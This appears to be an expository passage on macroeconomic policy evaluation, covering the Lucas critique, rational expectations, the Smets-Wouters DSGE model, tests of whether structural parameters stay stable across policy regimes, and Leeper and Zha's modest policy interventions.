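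*The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (Sargent, 1975) raised this problem in the dispute over the Phillips curve. Lucas's suppliers follow a natural rate theory, because they respond only to unexpected inflation, yet the equation fitted to their output had coefficients of 0.8 on this year's inflation and −0.4 on last year's. A rival theory, in which inflation has those effects whether or not anyone expected it, produces the same data. Beyer and Farmer quote Sargent's conclusion that evidence from a single estimation period can never settle whether the central bank should respond to the state of the economy.

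A change of regime can distinguish between the two theories. If the share of each year's inflation that carries over into the next rises from half to 90%, and people know it, the natural rate theory implies that the −0.4 will become −0.72, while the rival theory implies that it will not change.

When a theory imposes more restrictions than an economist needs to find the parameters, the extra ones can be used to test the theory. Sargent's *Estimation of Dynamic Labor Demand Schedules Under Rational Expectations* (1978) estimated firms' demand for labor from data on regular employment, overtime and real wages, and its model had extra restrictions of this kind. Economists had found the parameters of older models mostly by leaving variables out of equations. They might, for example, let household spending depend only on income. Lucas and Sargent objected that theory almost never justifies such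 omissions, because sensible households would use any variable that helped them forecast their income.

Beyer and Farmer considered most of the restrictions in models with rational expectations "just as incredible" as those in the Keynesian models they replaced. Economists had to assume, for instance, that the amount of money people hold does not affect how much they value another dollar of spending, but people can make the best possible choices whether or not this is true.

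Hansen notes that the method also requires economists to specify correctly what people know, which is often unclear. If solar firms read the draft budget, they will buy machines a year before a subsidy rises. An economist who assumes that they look only at past subsidies will get a and b wrong. In this case, the number of machines will help to predict next year's subsidy, which is a warning sign that economists can test for.

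Estimation became simple in principle for economists who trusted a whole model. They could choose the parameter values that maximize the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the observed data given those values. QuantEcon's *Stochastic Consumption, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Asset Returns* quotes Sargent's summary of this first and most optimistic response to Lucas: "A rational expectations equilibrium is a likelihood function. Maximize it."

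### From repaired models to calibrated ones

Few economists started with a complete new model. In the late 1970s some kept the equations of existing models, including the Federal Reserve's, and replaced only the expectations. They wanted to know, for example, what would happen if the money supply grew at a constant, publicly known rate. To find out, an economist can guess a path for expected inflation, run the model, and then adjust the guess and rerun the model until expected inflation matches the inflation the model produces.

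This fixes the most obvious fault with little work. But it leaves the other equations unchanged, and those may contain expectations that nobody labeled as such. Long lags in an investment equation may reflect slow construction, or they may reflect firms waiting to see whether a tax change lasts. In the second case, the lags should change with the policy rule, but the repaired model keeps them fixed.

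Lucas and Sargent wanted to start again from the principles that markets clear, meaning that prices move until supply equals demand, and that people act in their own interest. They called models built this way equilibrium models, though output and employment in them could move up and down indefinitely as people responded to random shocks. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's conference volume *After the Phillips Curve* (1978), they conceded that nobody had built a successful equilibrium model as detailed as the Federal Reserve's, and speculated about what they might have in ten years with some luck. Frank Morris, the president of the Boston Fed, remarked that ten years was a long time to wait.

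A more immediate difficulty for the new models was that recessions last for years. If people's forecasts are rational, this year's errors should not help to predict next year's, since people would have noticed the pattern and corrected for it. James Tobin, a leading Keynesian, doubted that a theory based on such errors could explain more than brief disturbances. Lucas and Sargent answered with Frisch's 1933 distinction between the shocks that hit an economy and the mechanisms that spread their effects over time. A single surprise can have effects for years if, for example, firms respond by starting large projects.

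Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built a model around such a mechanism in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982). Its households choose how much to consume, save and work. Its firms produce goods with capital and labor, and new capital takes four quarters to build. The shocks are random changes in productivity. After a favorable one, people work more and start more projects. Economists called this kind of model a real business cycle model because money plays no part in its ups and downs.

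Kydland and Prescott calibrated the model rather than maximizing a likelihood, taking most of its parameters from outside the data on business cycles. They set the share of income going to labor at 64%, in line with the national accounts, and assumed that capital wears out at 10% a year. They chose the size of the productivity shocks to make output in the model as variable as American output. Then they checked features they had not used to set the parameters, such as how much investment and hours of work vary and how closely each moves with output.

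Calibration is another way around the identification problem. In the subsidy example, suppose the economist knows that the firm borrows at 5% and assumes that this is its only reason to care less about the future. Then b is 1/1.05, or 0.95, and a single regime is enough to find that a is 1. The forecast depends on the value chosen for b. If the firm in fact requires a 15% return on its projects, b is 0.87, and the forecast for ρ = 0.9 falls from 6.9 machines to 5.0.

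Economists also had a less flattering reason for calibrating. In the interview where he gave his advice about likelihoods, Sargent recalled that after about five years of formal tests, Lucas and Prescott both told him that the tests were rejecting too many good models. It's reasonable to keep a simple model that fails a strict test, since every simple model is false in some respect. But it is hard to tell when a calibrated model has failed. In Kydland and Prescott's model, hours of work varied only about half as much as in the American data, and economists treated this as a puzzle rather than a refutation.

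Many economists also disliked these models' explanation of unemployment. If markets always clear, people work less in a recession because they choose to. Franco Modigliani said that equilibrium theory made the 1930s "a severe attack of contagious laziness." Central banks objected on practical grounds that they could not study monetary policy with a model in which it had no effect.

Cochrane (2014) argues in *Lucas and Sargent Revisited* that flexible prices were never central to the program. New Keynesian economists put slow-moving prices into models that otherwise had all of Lucas and Sargent's ingredients. These are what people usually mean by dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. They are dynamic because people's choices depend on the future, stochastic because random shocks hit the economy, and general equilibrium because they determine prices and quantities in all markets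 together.

### An estimated model with sticky prices

Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published the best-known model of this kind in their 2007 paper *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles*, after building a similar model of the euro area at the European Central Bank (ECB).

Households in the model decide how much to spend, save and work, given their income and the interest rate. They compare their spending with what they are used to, so they change it gradually. They own the economy's capital and pay extra costs if they change investment quickly. Firms hire labor, rent capital and set their own prices.

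Price setting works by lottery. Each quarter a random share of firms may choose a new price, and the others can only adjust their old one by a formula linked to inflation. Smets and Wouters estimated that about 66% of firms have to wait each quarter, so a chosen price lasts three quarters on average. Wages follow a similar lottery. A firm that gets the chance to set its price has to think about its costs over the whole period before its next chance. In the simplest version of the lottery, without the formula, this leads to

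inflation(t) = κ × ( cost(t) + β E[cost(t+1)] + β² E[cost(t+2)] + … )

where cost(t) is the percentage by which firms' costs, relative to their prices, exceed the normal level. This has the same form as the solar firm's decision. The weight β is about 0.99 for a quarter, and κ depends on the share s of firms that have to wait:

κ = (1 − s)(1 − βs) / s

With s = 0.66, κ is about 0.18. If 90% of any rise in costs carries over to the next quarter, inflation rises by 1.64 percentage points, at a quarterly rate, for each 1% rise in costs. If only half carries over, it rises by 0.35 points. The coefficient an economist would estimate from past data therefore depends on how long cost increases last, which depends partly on how the central bank responds to them.

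The central bank follows a policy rule too. With all quantities measured as departures from their normal levels, Smets and Wouters's estimate was roughly

rate(t) = 0.81 rate(t−1) + 0.19 × [ 2.04 inflation(t) + 0.08 gap(t) ] + 0.22 × change in gap(t) + shock(t)

The output gap is the difference between actual output and what output would be if prices and wages were flexible. If inflation rises by one point and stays there, the central bank raises its interest rate by 0.39 points at once and by about two points in the end. These numbers are λ, the part of the model that a new policy replaces.

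The model has seven random shocks, which affect productivity, the cost of turning savings into capital, the extra return that people require on risky assets, government spending, firms' markups, workers' wage demands and the central bank's interest rate. Smets and Wouters fitted it to seven quarterly series for the United States from 1966 to 2004: output, consumption, investment, hours worked, wages, inflation and the interest rate. Because there are as many shocks as series, the model can reproduce every past figure exactly if the shocks take the right values. Economists therefore judge it by whether the required shocks are plausible and how well it forecasts. Smets and Wouters found that it could compete with purely statistical models at forecasting data outside the sample.

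To estimate the model, a computer starts with a set of trial values for all the parameters. It solves for decision rules under which people's forecasts match what the model produces on average, and goes through the data one quarter at a time. In each quarter it forecasts the seven series, records how probable the actual figures were, and updates its estimate of the state of the economy. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the trial values. The computer repeats the procedure for many thousands of sets of trial values.

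Smets and Wouters used Bayesian estimation, which combines the likelihood with a prior, the economist's earlier judgment of which values are plausible. Their prior for the share of firms that have to wait was centered on 50%, and the data moved the estimate to 66%. They fixed a few other parameters in advance, including the rate at which capital wears out. The method is a compromise between maximum likelihood and calibration, but the prior can hide what the data leave undetermined. In the subsidy example, data from one regime narrow the answer to a curve of pairs of a and b. A prior favors one region of that curve and so produces a definite estimate of b, even though the data cannot distinguish that value from others on the curve. Readers can check for this by looking at how far each estimate moved when the economist changed the prior.

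To find out what a different policy would have done, the economist first finds the shocks that make the model reproduce history. The economist then changes the policy rule, for instance by raising the 2.04 to 3, but keeps preferences, technology and the price lottery the same. Solving the model again gives new decision rules for every household and firm, and the computer runs the old shocks through the new rules.

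The older simulations did not solve the model again, and the inflation equation shows how much that can matter. Suppose costs rise by 1%, and under a tougher policy rule half of the increase disappears by the next quarter, instead of a tenth. An economist who keeps the old coefficient of 1.64 will predict inflation 0.82 points above normal in that quarter. With the new coefficient of 0.35, it is 0.18 points above normal. This example assumes the tougher rule's effect on costs, which the full model would work out. Most of the improvement comes from firms raising their prices less because they expect costs to come back down.

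The result describes an economy that has already adjusted to the new rule because, as Hansen notes, rational expectations let economists compare equilibria but not describe the transition between them. Central banks often ask a smaller question, such as what would happen if they kept interest rates half a point higher for a few quarters. Economists can study this by adding shocks to the existing rule, as long as people still believe that rule is in force. Beyer and Farmer mention work by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha on such "modest policy interventions," which stay within a regime.

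The price lottery is the part of the model that fits the original program least well. Lucas and Sargent argued in 1978 that economists can't take the form of wage contracts as given when they compare policies, because people write different contracts when inflation is high. They cited differences between high-inflation and low-inflation countries, and changes in American contracts over the previous 25 years. The same reasoning applies to the lottery's fixed chance of changing a price. Whether that chance and the other supposedly structural parameters have stayed the same is an empirical question.

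### What central banks run

Central banks maintain DSGE models alongside other kinds of model. In 2025 the New York Fed was still publishing regular forecasts from its DSGE model, which extends the Smets and Wouters model with a more detailed treatment of credit. The bank says these are not official forecasts and are only one input into its research staff's forecasting.

The ECB uses a DSGE model of the euro area, the New Area-Wide Model, and a larger semi-structural model, ECB-BASE. A semi-structural model combines equations derived from people's choices with others that its builders chose largely to fit the data. When ECB staff estimated in 2023 how much the bank's recent interest rate increases would lower inflation, they ran two DSGE models and ECB-BASE and reported all three results. Using several models is sensible when nobody knows which is closest to the truth, though an average of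 the three is not necessarily better than the best one.

The Bank of England went further than most in putting a DSGE model, COMPASS, at the center of its forecasting. It used dozens of other models to check the results and cover what COMPASS left out. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that it replace COMPASS or at least overhaul it. The Bank agreed to act on the recommendations.

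The Federal Reserve Board's main model, FRB/US, is also semi-structural, and its users can choose how people in the model form expectations. In one setting, people forecast with a small statistical model fitted to past data. In another, their forecasts match those of FRB/US itself, and users can limit this setting to some groups, such as investors in financial markets. The statistical setting is convenient, and reasonable for simulating a short departure from the usual policy. But the small model's coefficients come from years under the old policy rule, so the Lucas critique applies when users simulate a permanent change to that rule with this setting.

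## Do the supposedly fixed parameters stay fixed?

After Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979, the Fed began to raise interest rates much more sharply when inflation rose. This gave economists a chance to test the Lucas critique. If people's decision rules depend on the policy rule, relations fitted to data from before 1979 should have shifted afterward, while structural parameters should have stayed the same. Economists have had trouble confirming that the fitted relations shifted, and they have often found that the supposedly structural parameters changed.

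### Old relations under a new policy

The trucking company in the earlier example buys one fewer truck for each cent of fuel tax, because it expects the government to reverse half of any increase. If the government starts to keep 90% of each increase and the company knows this, the critique implies that it will buy 1.8 fewer trucks for each cent. An economist with data from both periods can check this by fitting an equation for the tax in each period, to confirm that the government's behavior changed, and then another for truck purchases. If the tax equation has shifted but the company still buys one fewer truck for each cent, its response does not seem to depend on the policy rule. Econometricians then say that the tax is superexogenous, and they call the procedure a superexogeneity test.

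Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's essay and found virtually no evidence in them for the critique. Their own superexogeneity test, on the demand for money in the United Kingdom, went against the critique, and they pointed to numerous other studies with the same result. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a quantitative review of the literature, found that the apparent support disappeared once it excluded questionably specified models.

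But a relation may pass the test because policy changed too little to matter, because people did not revise their expectations, or because the test is too weak to detect a shift that happened.

In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) argued that economists should treat the Lucas critique as a hypothesis and test it separately for each model. They also wanted Lucas's remedy tested, since the parameters of a microfounded model will also shift if it misstates people's aims or how they form expectations. Using American data from 1966 to 1997, they compared equations in which inflation and output depend on expected future values with equations that contain only past values. The backward-looking equations accounted for 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% of the variation in output. The forward-looking ones fitted worse than a constant, although Estrella and Fuhrer note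 that this measure is not entirely fair to their estimation method. Some forward-looking models were also less stable than the backward-looking ones when policy changed.

They also checked whether the Federal Reserve's own behavior had changed. They fitted an equation for its interest rate to data up to the third quarter of 1979, and the equation's errors more than doubled in size afterward. Yet only one of their two formal tests found a break at that date. If a standard test can miss the best-known monetary policy change of the period, it could easily miss a smaller change in how households and firms respond.

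### Small effects or weak tests

Economists can measure how often a test misses a shift by running it on simulated data, where they know whether a shift occurred. Lindé (2001) did this in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, using a real business cycle model in which the critique holds and has sizable effects. The superexogeneity test could not detect these effects in small samples.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, thought the effects themselves were small. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's model reproduced the movements of the real economy poorly and described monetary policy by the quantity of money, which is hard to interpret for much of the postwar period. Rudebusch instead used New Keynesian models with varying degrees of forward-looking behavior, and policy rules that other economists had estimated from the Federal Reserve's behavior before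 and after about 1980. Each simulation ran for 30 years under an early rule and 30 years under a later one. People in the model learned the new rule at once and believed it would last.

Rudebusch then fitted backward-looking equations to the simulated data and applied a Chow test. This test fits an equation to the whole sample and to each half separately, then checks whether the separate fits reduce the errors by more than chance would explain. At the usual setting, it falsely detects a change in 5% of samples that have none. In the forward-looking economies, where the true relations had changed, it typically detected a change in about 6% of samples and never in more than 16%.

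That may only mean that the Chow test is weak, so Rudebusch also looked at the coefficients. The sum of the coefficients on past inflation, which measures how long inflation persists, differed by at most 0.18 across six policy rules. When he made the economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the coefficients shifted more, but the test still missed the shifts in more than half of the samples.

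Rudebusch adjusted the estimated rules in a way that probably made the effects smaller. In two of the rules for the years before 1979, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by only 0.8 or 0.9 points for each point of inflation. Under such a rule, higher inflation makes borrowing cheaper after allowing for inflation, which encourages spending and may push inflation up further. Rudebusch's method requires a stable economy, so he raised both figures to 1.1 and raised the figures for the later rules to keep the difference between the two periods about the same.

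Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, kept the weak early response. In their simulations, the Federal Reserve raises its rate by 0.4 points per point of inflation in the first period and by 1.5 points in the second. Under the weak rule, more than one path of the economy is consistent with rational expectations, output and inflation are more volatile, and inflation returns to normal more slowly. Moving to the stronger rule cuts the persistence of inflation from 0.69 to 0.29, on a measure similar to Rudebusch's sum of coefficients.

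It also cut the typical errors of the fitted equations by half or more. The Chow test assumes that errors are equally large in both periods. It compares any improvement in fit with the average size of the errors, so the larger errors of the first period can hide a change that would be obvious in the second. Lubik and Surico corrected for this by rescaling the data from each period according to the size of its errors. They had built a change of policy into every sample, so an ideal test would detect a change 100% of the time.

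| Change in the response to a point of inflation | Quarters before and after | Equation | Alarms, standard test | Alarms, corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1.5 | 82 and 61 | Output | 3% | 17% |
| 0.4 to 1.5 | 82 and 61 | Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| 0.4 to 1.5 | 150 and 150 | Output | 3% | 12% |
| 0.4 to 1.5 | 150 and 150 | Inflation | 19% | 78% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 82 and 61 | Output | 6% | 16% |
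| 1.5 to 2.5 | 82 and 61 | Inflation | 10% | 23% |

With samples as long as the real ones, even the corrected test missed the shift more often than not. A finding of "no significant change" is therefore poor evidence that a relation is stable. (A company would face the same difficulty if it relied on such a test to warn it that customers had started reacting to its AI agent.)

Lubik and Surico also applied the standard test to American data from 1960 to 2005 and found no change in the equations for output and inflation. The corrected tests found one break in each, in 1983 for output and 1981 for inflation, and one in the Federal Reserve's equation in 1980. These dates fit the critique fairly well. But unlike the simulations, the historical data don't isolate the effect of policy, since oil prices, for example, also behaved differently in the 1980s.

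Rudebusch doubted that weak tests were the whole explanation, because similar tests had rejected the stability of other models, including several microfounded ones. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how weakly the Federal Reserve responded to inflation before 1979. If its response was well below one for one, the change that followed was large enough to make the old relations misleading. If the response rose from 1.5 to 2.5, for example, the effects are much smaller in Lubik and Surico's own simulations, and backward-looking equations may remain usable. But Rudebusch warned that a relation that survived past policy changes may still fail under a rule unlike any people have experienced. Economists wanted microfounded models mainly for those cases.

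### Price setting that follows inflation

Economists who use the Smets and Wouters model to compare policies hold fixed the share of firms that cannot choose a new price in a given quarter. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, tested whether that share had stayed the same.

They estimated a similar model on 184 quarters of American data, from 1955 to 2000. The data covered output, hours worked, consumer prices, the Federal Reserve's interest rate and the relative price of investment goods. They began with all parameters fixed, then let one at a time drift from quarter to quarter. People in the model know that the parameter drifts and allow for this in their decisions. Most earlier studies had split the data at 1979, which implies that nobody before that year thought policy might change.

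The Federal Reserve's response to inflation was slightly above one for one until the early 1970s, and at times below it. The response rose steeply after Volcker's appointment, reached six for one in one quarter of the early 1980s, and then declined slowly. This pattern agreed with earlier work.

The price-setting parameters drifted too. In the late 1950s, when inflation was low, firms went a long time between choosing new prices. The interval shortened in the 1960s as inflation rose and lengthened again from the late 1970s. Wages also became less sticky during the inflation of the 1970s and stickier after inflation fell.

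Firms have a good reason to behave like this. If inflation is 2%, a firm that leaves its price alone for a year falls about 2% behind, which may cost it less than working out a new price and informing its customers. At 10% inflation, waiting is expensive, so the share of firms that wait depends on policy, much as Lucas and Sargent had argued about wage contracts. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez recommended models with state-dependent pricing, in which a firm changes its price once it is far enough from the best one. These models are harder to solve.

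The evidence has weak points, and Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez raised some of them themselves. Their sample is short, so the estimates are imprecise. They also assumed that the random shocks were equally volatile throughout, although they had found elsewhere that the volatility changed. A period of larger shocks could therefore appear in their estimates as a change in price setting, much as a change in the relations can appear as noise in a Chow test.

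Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, objected that Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez let only one parameter drift at a time. When they allowed price setting to change, they held the policy rule fixed. Suppose that after 1979 the Federal Reserve brought inflation back to its target faster, while firms set prices exactly as before. With the policy rule fixed, the faster return would show up in the estimates as a change in the pricing parameter. The economist would then conclude that price setting had drifted when only monetary policy had changed. Cogley acknowledged that letting all the parameters drift together was beyond the computing methods of the time.

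Cogley and Argia Sbordone had tried a different shortcut. They let the trend of inflation drift, which they interpreted as changes in the Federal Reserve's long-run target, and looked for a single set of pricing parameters that would fit five dates between 1961 and the early 2000s. They found one, in which about 60% of firms keep their price each quarter. With these parameters, their model's inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a purely statistical model, and letting the pricing parameters vary improved the fit very little. The estimate implies that a typical price lasts 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months that other economists had found in records of individual prices. Cogley and Sbordone had not used those records, so the agreement is strong support for their estimate.

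Schorfheide (2008), in a second *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, fitted a fixed-parameter model separately to three periods. This let every parameter differ between periods, which avoids Cogley's objection.

| Period | Fed's response to a point of inflation | Inflation target, per year | Share of firms that wait each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–1969 | 1.99 | 3.8% | 78% |
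| 1970–1979 | 1.58 | 6.1% | 57% |
| 1987–2004 | 2.56 | 3.3% | 79% |

The share of firms that wait to change their prices was lower in the inflationary decade, as Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez had found, and the ranges of uncertainty barely overlapped. In the simplified pricing equation from the previous section, reducing that share from 78% to 57% makes inflation about five times as responsive to firms' costs.

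In the full model, the consequences for policy were much smaller. Schorfheide simulated an unexpected quarter-point interest rate cut and calculated how much inflation rose relative to output. The ranges for the three periods largely overlapped. An economist with data from the 1970s and one with data from 1987 to 2004 would disagree about how often firms change prices, but would give similar advice about the effects of the cut. One reason is that other estimates also changed, such as wages appearing less sticky in the last period.

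The overlapping ranges don't prove that the trade-off stayed the same, because the ranges were wide and the periods were short. Schorfheide also measured the effect of a surprise under each period's existing rule. A new rule could have a larger effect, because it would also change what firms expect.

Schorfheide also doubted the neat account of price setting. In the drifting estimates, prices were least sticky in 1965, long before inflation peaked. Firms also seemed to rely less on automatic adjustment for past inflation in the late 1970s, when one might expect them to rely on it more. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez suggested that firms had switched to choosing new prices more often. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because high inflation would then be consistent with either more or less automatic adjustment.

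The economist Leonid Hurwicz pointed out in 1962 that whether a relation is structural depends on which changes an economist is considering. The assumption that a fixed share of firms wait to change their prices may be good for comparing policies that keep inflation between 1% and 4%, but bad for a policy that allows 10%.

### Drift without a change in anyone's preferences

Even a reliable finding of drift would not show that policy caused it. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez give an example with two generations, in which the young work and save and the old live off their savings. An economist mistakenly fits a model with a single household that lives forever, and estimates how patient that household is. When the birth rate changes, the estimate changes too, even though people's patience and government policy have stayed the same. This happens because the young and the old spend differently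 and their shares of the population have changed.

Policy can also change an estimated preference without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose that 40% of households have no savings and spend all of an extra dollar, while the other 60% spend 5 cents of it, for an average of 43 cents. Tax rebates then let half of the households without savings build some up, and they start behaving like the rest. The average falls to 24 cents. In a model with one representative household, that household seems to have become more patient, although the rebates changed only the share of households with savings.

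In *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Policy-(In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters* (2013), Chang, Kim and Schorfheide simulated an economy of many households that differed in earnings and savings and could insure against lost income only by saving. They then fitted a DSGE model with one representative household to data from this economy under different policies. Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, reports that several parameters varied considerably between policies, including ones that were supposed to describe preferences and technology. The resulting errors in predicting the effects of fiscal policy were substantially larger than the model's implied margins of uncertainty.

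Misspecification can also be fairly harmless. Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi simulated firms with state-dependent pricing and fitted a model with the price lottery. According to Hurtado, the estimated parameters shifted when monetary policy changed, some by economically meaningful amounts, but using the wrong model to choose monetary policy did little damage. Whether drift matters therefore depends on the decision the model is used to make.

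Schorfheide used American data on hours, wages, consumption and taxes from 1949 to 2003 to calculate how willing to work households must have been for a simple model to fit exactly. When the tax rate on earnings rose by one percentage point, this supposed preference rose by about 1%. It seems likelier that the model leaves something out, such as work done at home or the difficulty of finding a job, than that higher taxes make people more willing to work. Either way, an economist who used the model to evaluate a tax increase would get the wrong answer.

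Economists can try to model the drift as well as detect it. In *Detecting and Analyzing the Effects of Time-Varying Parameters in DSGE Models*, Canova, Ferroni and Matthes offer tests to distinguish parameters that change for outside reasons from parameters that respond to the state of the economy. They applied the tests to a model of banks in which one parameter governs how much banks can borrow. The model fitted much better when that parameter depended on the banks' net worth. If it does, an economist could calculate how much a policy that raises banks' net worth would change their borrowing limit. This extends Lucas's original proposal to a parameter that modelers had thought was fixed, but it adds the assumption that the link between net worth and borrowing does not itself depend on policy.

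### What a DSGE model would have advised in the 1970s

Hurtado asked whether American policymakers would have received better advice in the 1970s from the Smets and Wouters model than from their Phillips curves. He estimated the model on data from 1948 to 1967, then added one year of data at a time and re-estimated it, as a central bank would have done. Each time, he simulated an unexpected one-point cut in the interest rate.

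With data up to 1967, the model implied that the cut would raise output in the first year by about twice as much as it raised inflation. Averaged over three years, the ratio was close to 2.5. The Federal Reserve then pursued an expansionary policy, especially from 1970 to 1972. With data up to 1973, the first-year ratio was only about 1.0 and the three-year ratio about 1.4. The trade-off implied by an old-fashioned Phillips curve, also estimated on successive samples, worsened similarly between 1969 and 1975. Policymakers with the modern model would also have seen an attractive short-run trade-off that got worse after they tried to use it.

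Hurtado traced nearly all of the change to four parameters. Moving the end of the data from 1970 to 1973 lowered the estimated share of workers who had to wait before choosing a new wage from 84% to 75%, and raised the estimated strength of household spending habits from 0.47 to 0.75. The other two parameters describe how willing households are to work more for higher pay and to move spending between periods. Three more years of data should not change the habit estimate that much, so it probably reflected something missing from the model. Hurtado also estimated the model on successive 20-year periods between 1948 and 2011, and most parameters drifted. Neither making prices much more flexible nor replacing rational expectations with backward-looking ones solved the problem.

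The comparison is a little unfair to the DSGE model, which rules out any permanent gain in output from permanently higher inflation. Lucas had attacked the belief in such a gain. Hurtado grants this difference but doubts it would have mattered much to officials who wanted a boom before the 1972 election. He also accepts that the exercise doesn't prove monetary policy caused the shift, since a lot was happening in those years. Whatever the cause, an adviser would have had a problem, because the estimates changed just when policymakers most needed them to stay fixed.

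### Keynesian replies and the dispute over DSGE models

The economists whose models Lucas criticized did not give up. In *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) separate two claims that Lucas's essay tends to merge. The first is a rule for building models, that parameters should not depend on policy. The second is an explanation of the 1970s, that inflation and unemployment rose together because people had adapted to a new policy.

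Keynesians disputed both. Lawrence Klein, who had built some of the leading models, agreed that expectations deserved more attention, but he wanted economists to study empirically how people form them instead of assuming rational expectations. If people learn slowly or rely on rules of thumb, a model that assumes they understand a new policy immediately can be just as wrong as one that assumes they never notice it. Klein's approach is difficult, however, because it requires evidence on how expectations change under a policy nobody has tried.

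Klein, Alan Blinder and Otto Eckstein questioned whether shifts in behavior could explain the stagflation of the 1970s. Keynesians looked for such shifts when policy changed and concluded that the stagflation had other main causes. Blinder emphasized sharp increases in food and energy prices. The later tests give this reply some support, since many relations changed less than Lucas's followers had expected. But even if an oil shock explains the 1970s, people may still respond to the next change of policy.

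Rudebusch summarizes a different objection from Christopher Sims. Lucas's method compares policy rules as if each would last forever, but people know that governments change course, and they assign probabilities to the rules that might be in force. They may already have allowed for a change that an economist would call a new regime, in which case their decision rules need not change. In Lucas's own example of the investment tax credit, firms likewise know how often the credit comes and goes. Sims's point explains well why many historical changes had small effects, but it is less reassuring about a policy that people had never considered possible.

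After the 2008 financial crisis, the dispute turned to the models that economists had built in response to Lucas. Paul Romer argued in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016) that DSGE modelers identify their parameters with assumptions no more credible than those Lucas and Sargent had rejected in Keynesian models. If a parameter's estimate comes mostly from the economist's prior, the parameter will appear fixed after a policy change, however much behavior has changed. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez reduced this danger by using flat priors, which let the data determine most of the estimates, and they found that the parameters drifted.

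Olivier Blanchard's *Do DSGE Models Have a Future?* (2016) objected that the models' basic equations for household spending and price setting are at odds with the evidence, because households look too far ahead and inflation adjusts too quickly. Modelers usually compensate by adding spending habits and automatic price increases linked to past inflation. These additions help the models fit the past, but that is no reason to expect them to hold under a new policy. The automatic increases are especially doubtful because, if firms made them, every price would change every quarter, whereas Cogley cites evidence that about three quarters of prices stay the same from one month to the next.

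Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt defended the models in *On DSGE Models* (2018). They argued that a policy usually sets off several opposing effects, and that economists can't experiment on whole economies to find out which is stronger. A DSGE model, they said, lets economists weigh the effects openly, and its builders revise it when the evidence goes against it. The work on price setting supports their point about revision, since Cogley and Sbordone could drop automatic price increases and still fit the data. But revising a model after its parameters have shifted does not help a policymaker who has already relied on it. Hurtado concludes that economists should stop rejecting less theoretical models merely by citing the Lucas critique, because they do not yet have an alternative that is immune to it.

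## Evaluating new policies with less theory, and testing models on policies they have not seen

An economist who can't count on structural parameters staying fixed may still be able to answer some questions without them. Central banks mostly decide whether to move interest rates by a quarter or half a point, and such a decision may not change people's view of the policy rule. In that case the Lucas critique gives the bank no reason to distrust relations estimated from past data. Kocherlakota, in *Practical Policy Evaluation*, points out that few policymakers choose between whole rules. He models a policymaker who makes a single decision in a long sequence of similar ones, and finds that under fairly weak conditions regressions on past data can identify the best choice.

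### Rules that people expect to change

Sims objected that Lucas treats each rule as permanent, although people know that governments change course. According to *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003), Sims, Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon thought this illogical because people whose forecasts match the true probabilities can't have given zero probability to a change of rule that the government was about to make. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon wanted economists to treat policy as random, like anything else that changes in a partly unpredictable way.

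The solar panel firm adds 1.90 machines per extra dollar of subsidy if the government always carries over half of any extra subsidy to the next year, and 6.90 if the share is always 90%. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of switching between these two rules each year, and the firm always knows which one is in force. The firm then adds 2.47 machines per dollar under the first rule and 4.85 under the second. A switch therefore changes the firm's response slightly less than half as much as it would if the firm expected each rule to be permanent.

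The old relation still fails after a switch, so the objection does not refute the critique. But Lucas and Sargent's remedy fails too. An economist who measures 2.47 and 4.85 and treats each rule as permanent will calculate that b, the weight the firm gives to next year's dollar, is 0.76, when it is actually 0.95. If the government then passes a law that permanently fixes the share at 90%, and the firm believes it, the economist will predict 4.85 machines per dollar, but the firm will add 6.90.

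### Actions too small to suggest a new rule

Leeper and Zha built a model in which people have to work out which policy regime is in force. The central bank lets the money supply grow slowly in one regime and quickly in the other, and it switches between them at random without announcing it. Money growth also varies randomly from month to month within each regime, so people can only infer the regime from past growth, which they do using Bayes' rule.

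Suppose the bank wants somewhat faster money growth for a while, without leaving the slow regime. Leeper and Zha distinguish the direct effects of such a move, which are what happens to output and prices if people go on believing in the slow regime, from its expectations-formation effects, which come from people starting to suspect that the regime has changed. An adviser whose model describes only the slow regime can calculate only the direct effects, so the adviser needs a way to tell whether the expectations-formation effects are small enough to ignore.

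Leeper and Zha's test compares the direct effect of the planned action with the effects of the bank's ordinary random departures from its rule. Over a horizon of K months,

modesty statistic = [ C(0) e(K) + C(1) e(K−1) + … + C(K−1) e(1) ] / √( C(0)² + C(1)² + … + C(K−1)² )

Here e(j) is the planned departure in month j, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary departures, and C(s) is the effect of a one-standard-deviation departure after s months. Leeper and Zha call an action modest if the statistic stays well short of 2 in either direction. People then see nothing they wouldn't expect under the existing rule.

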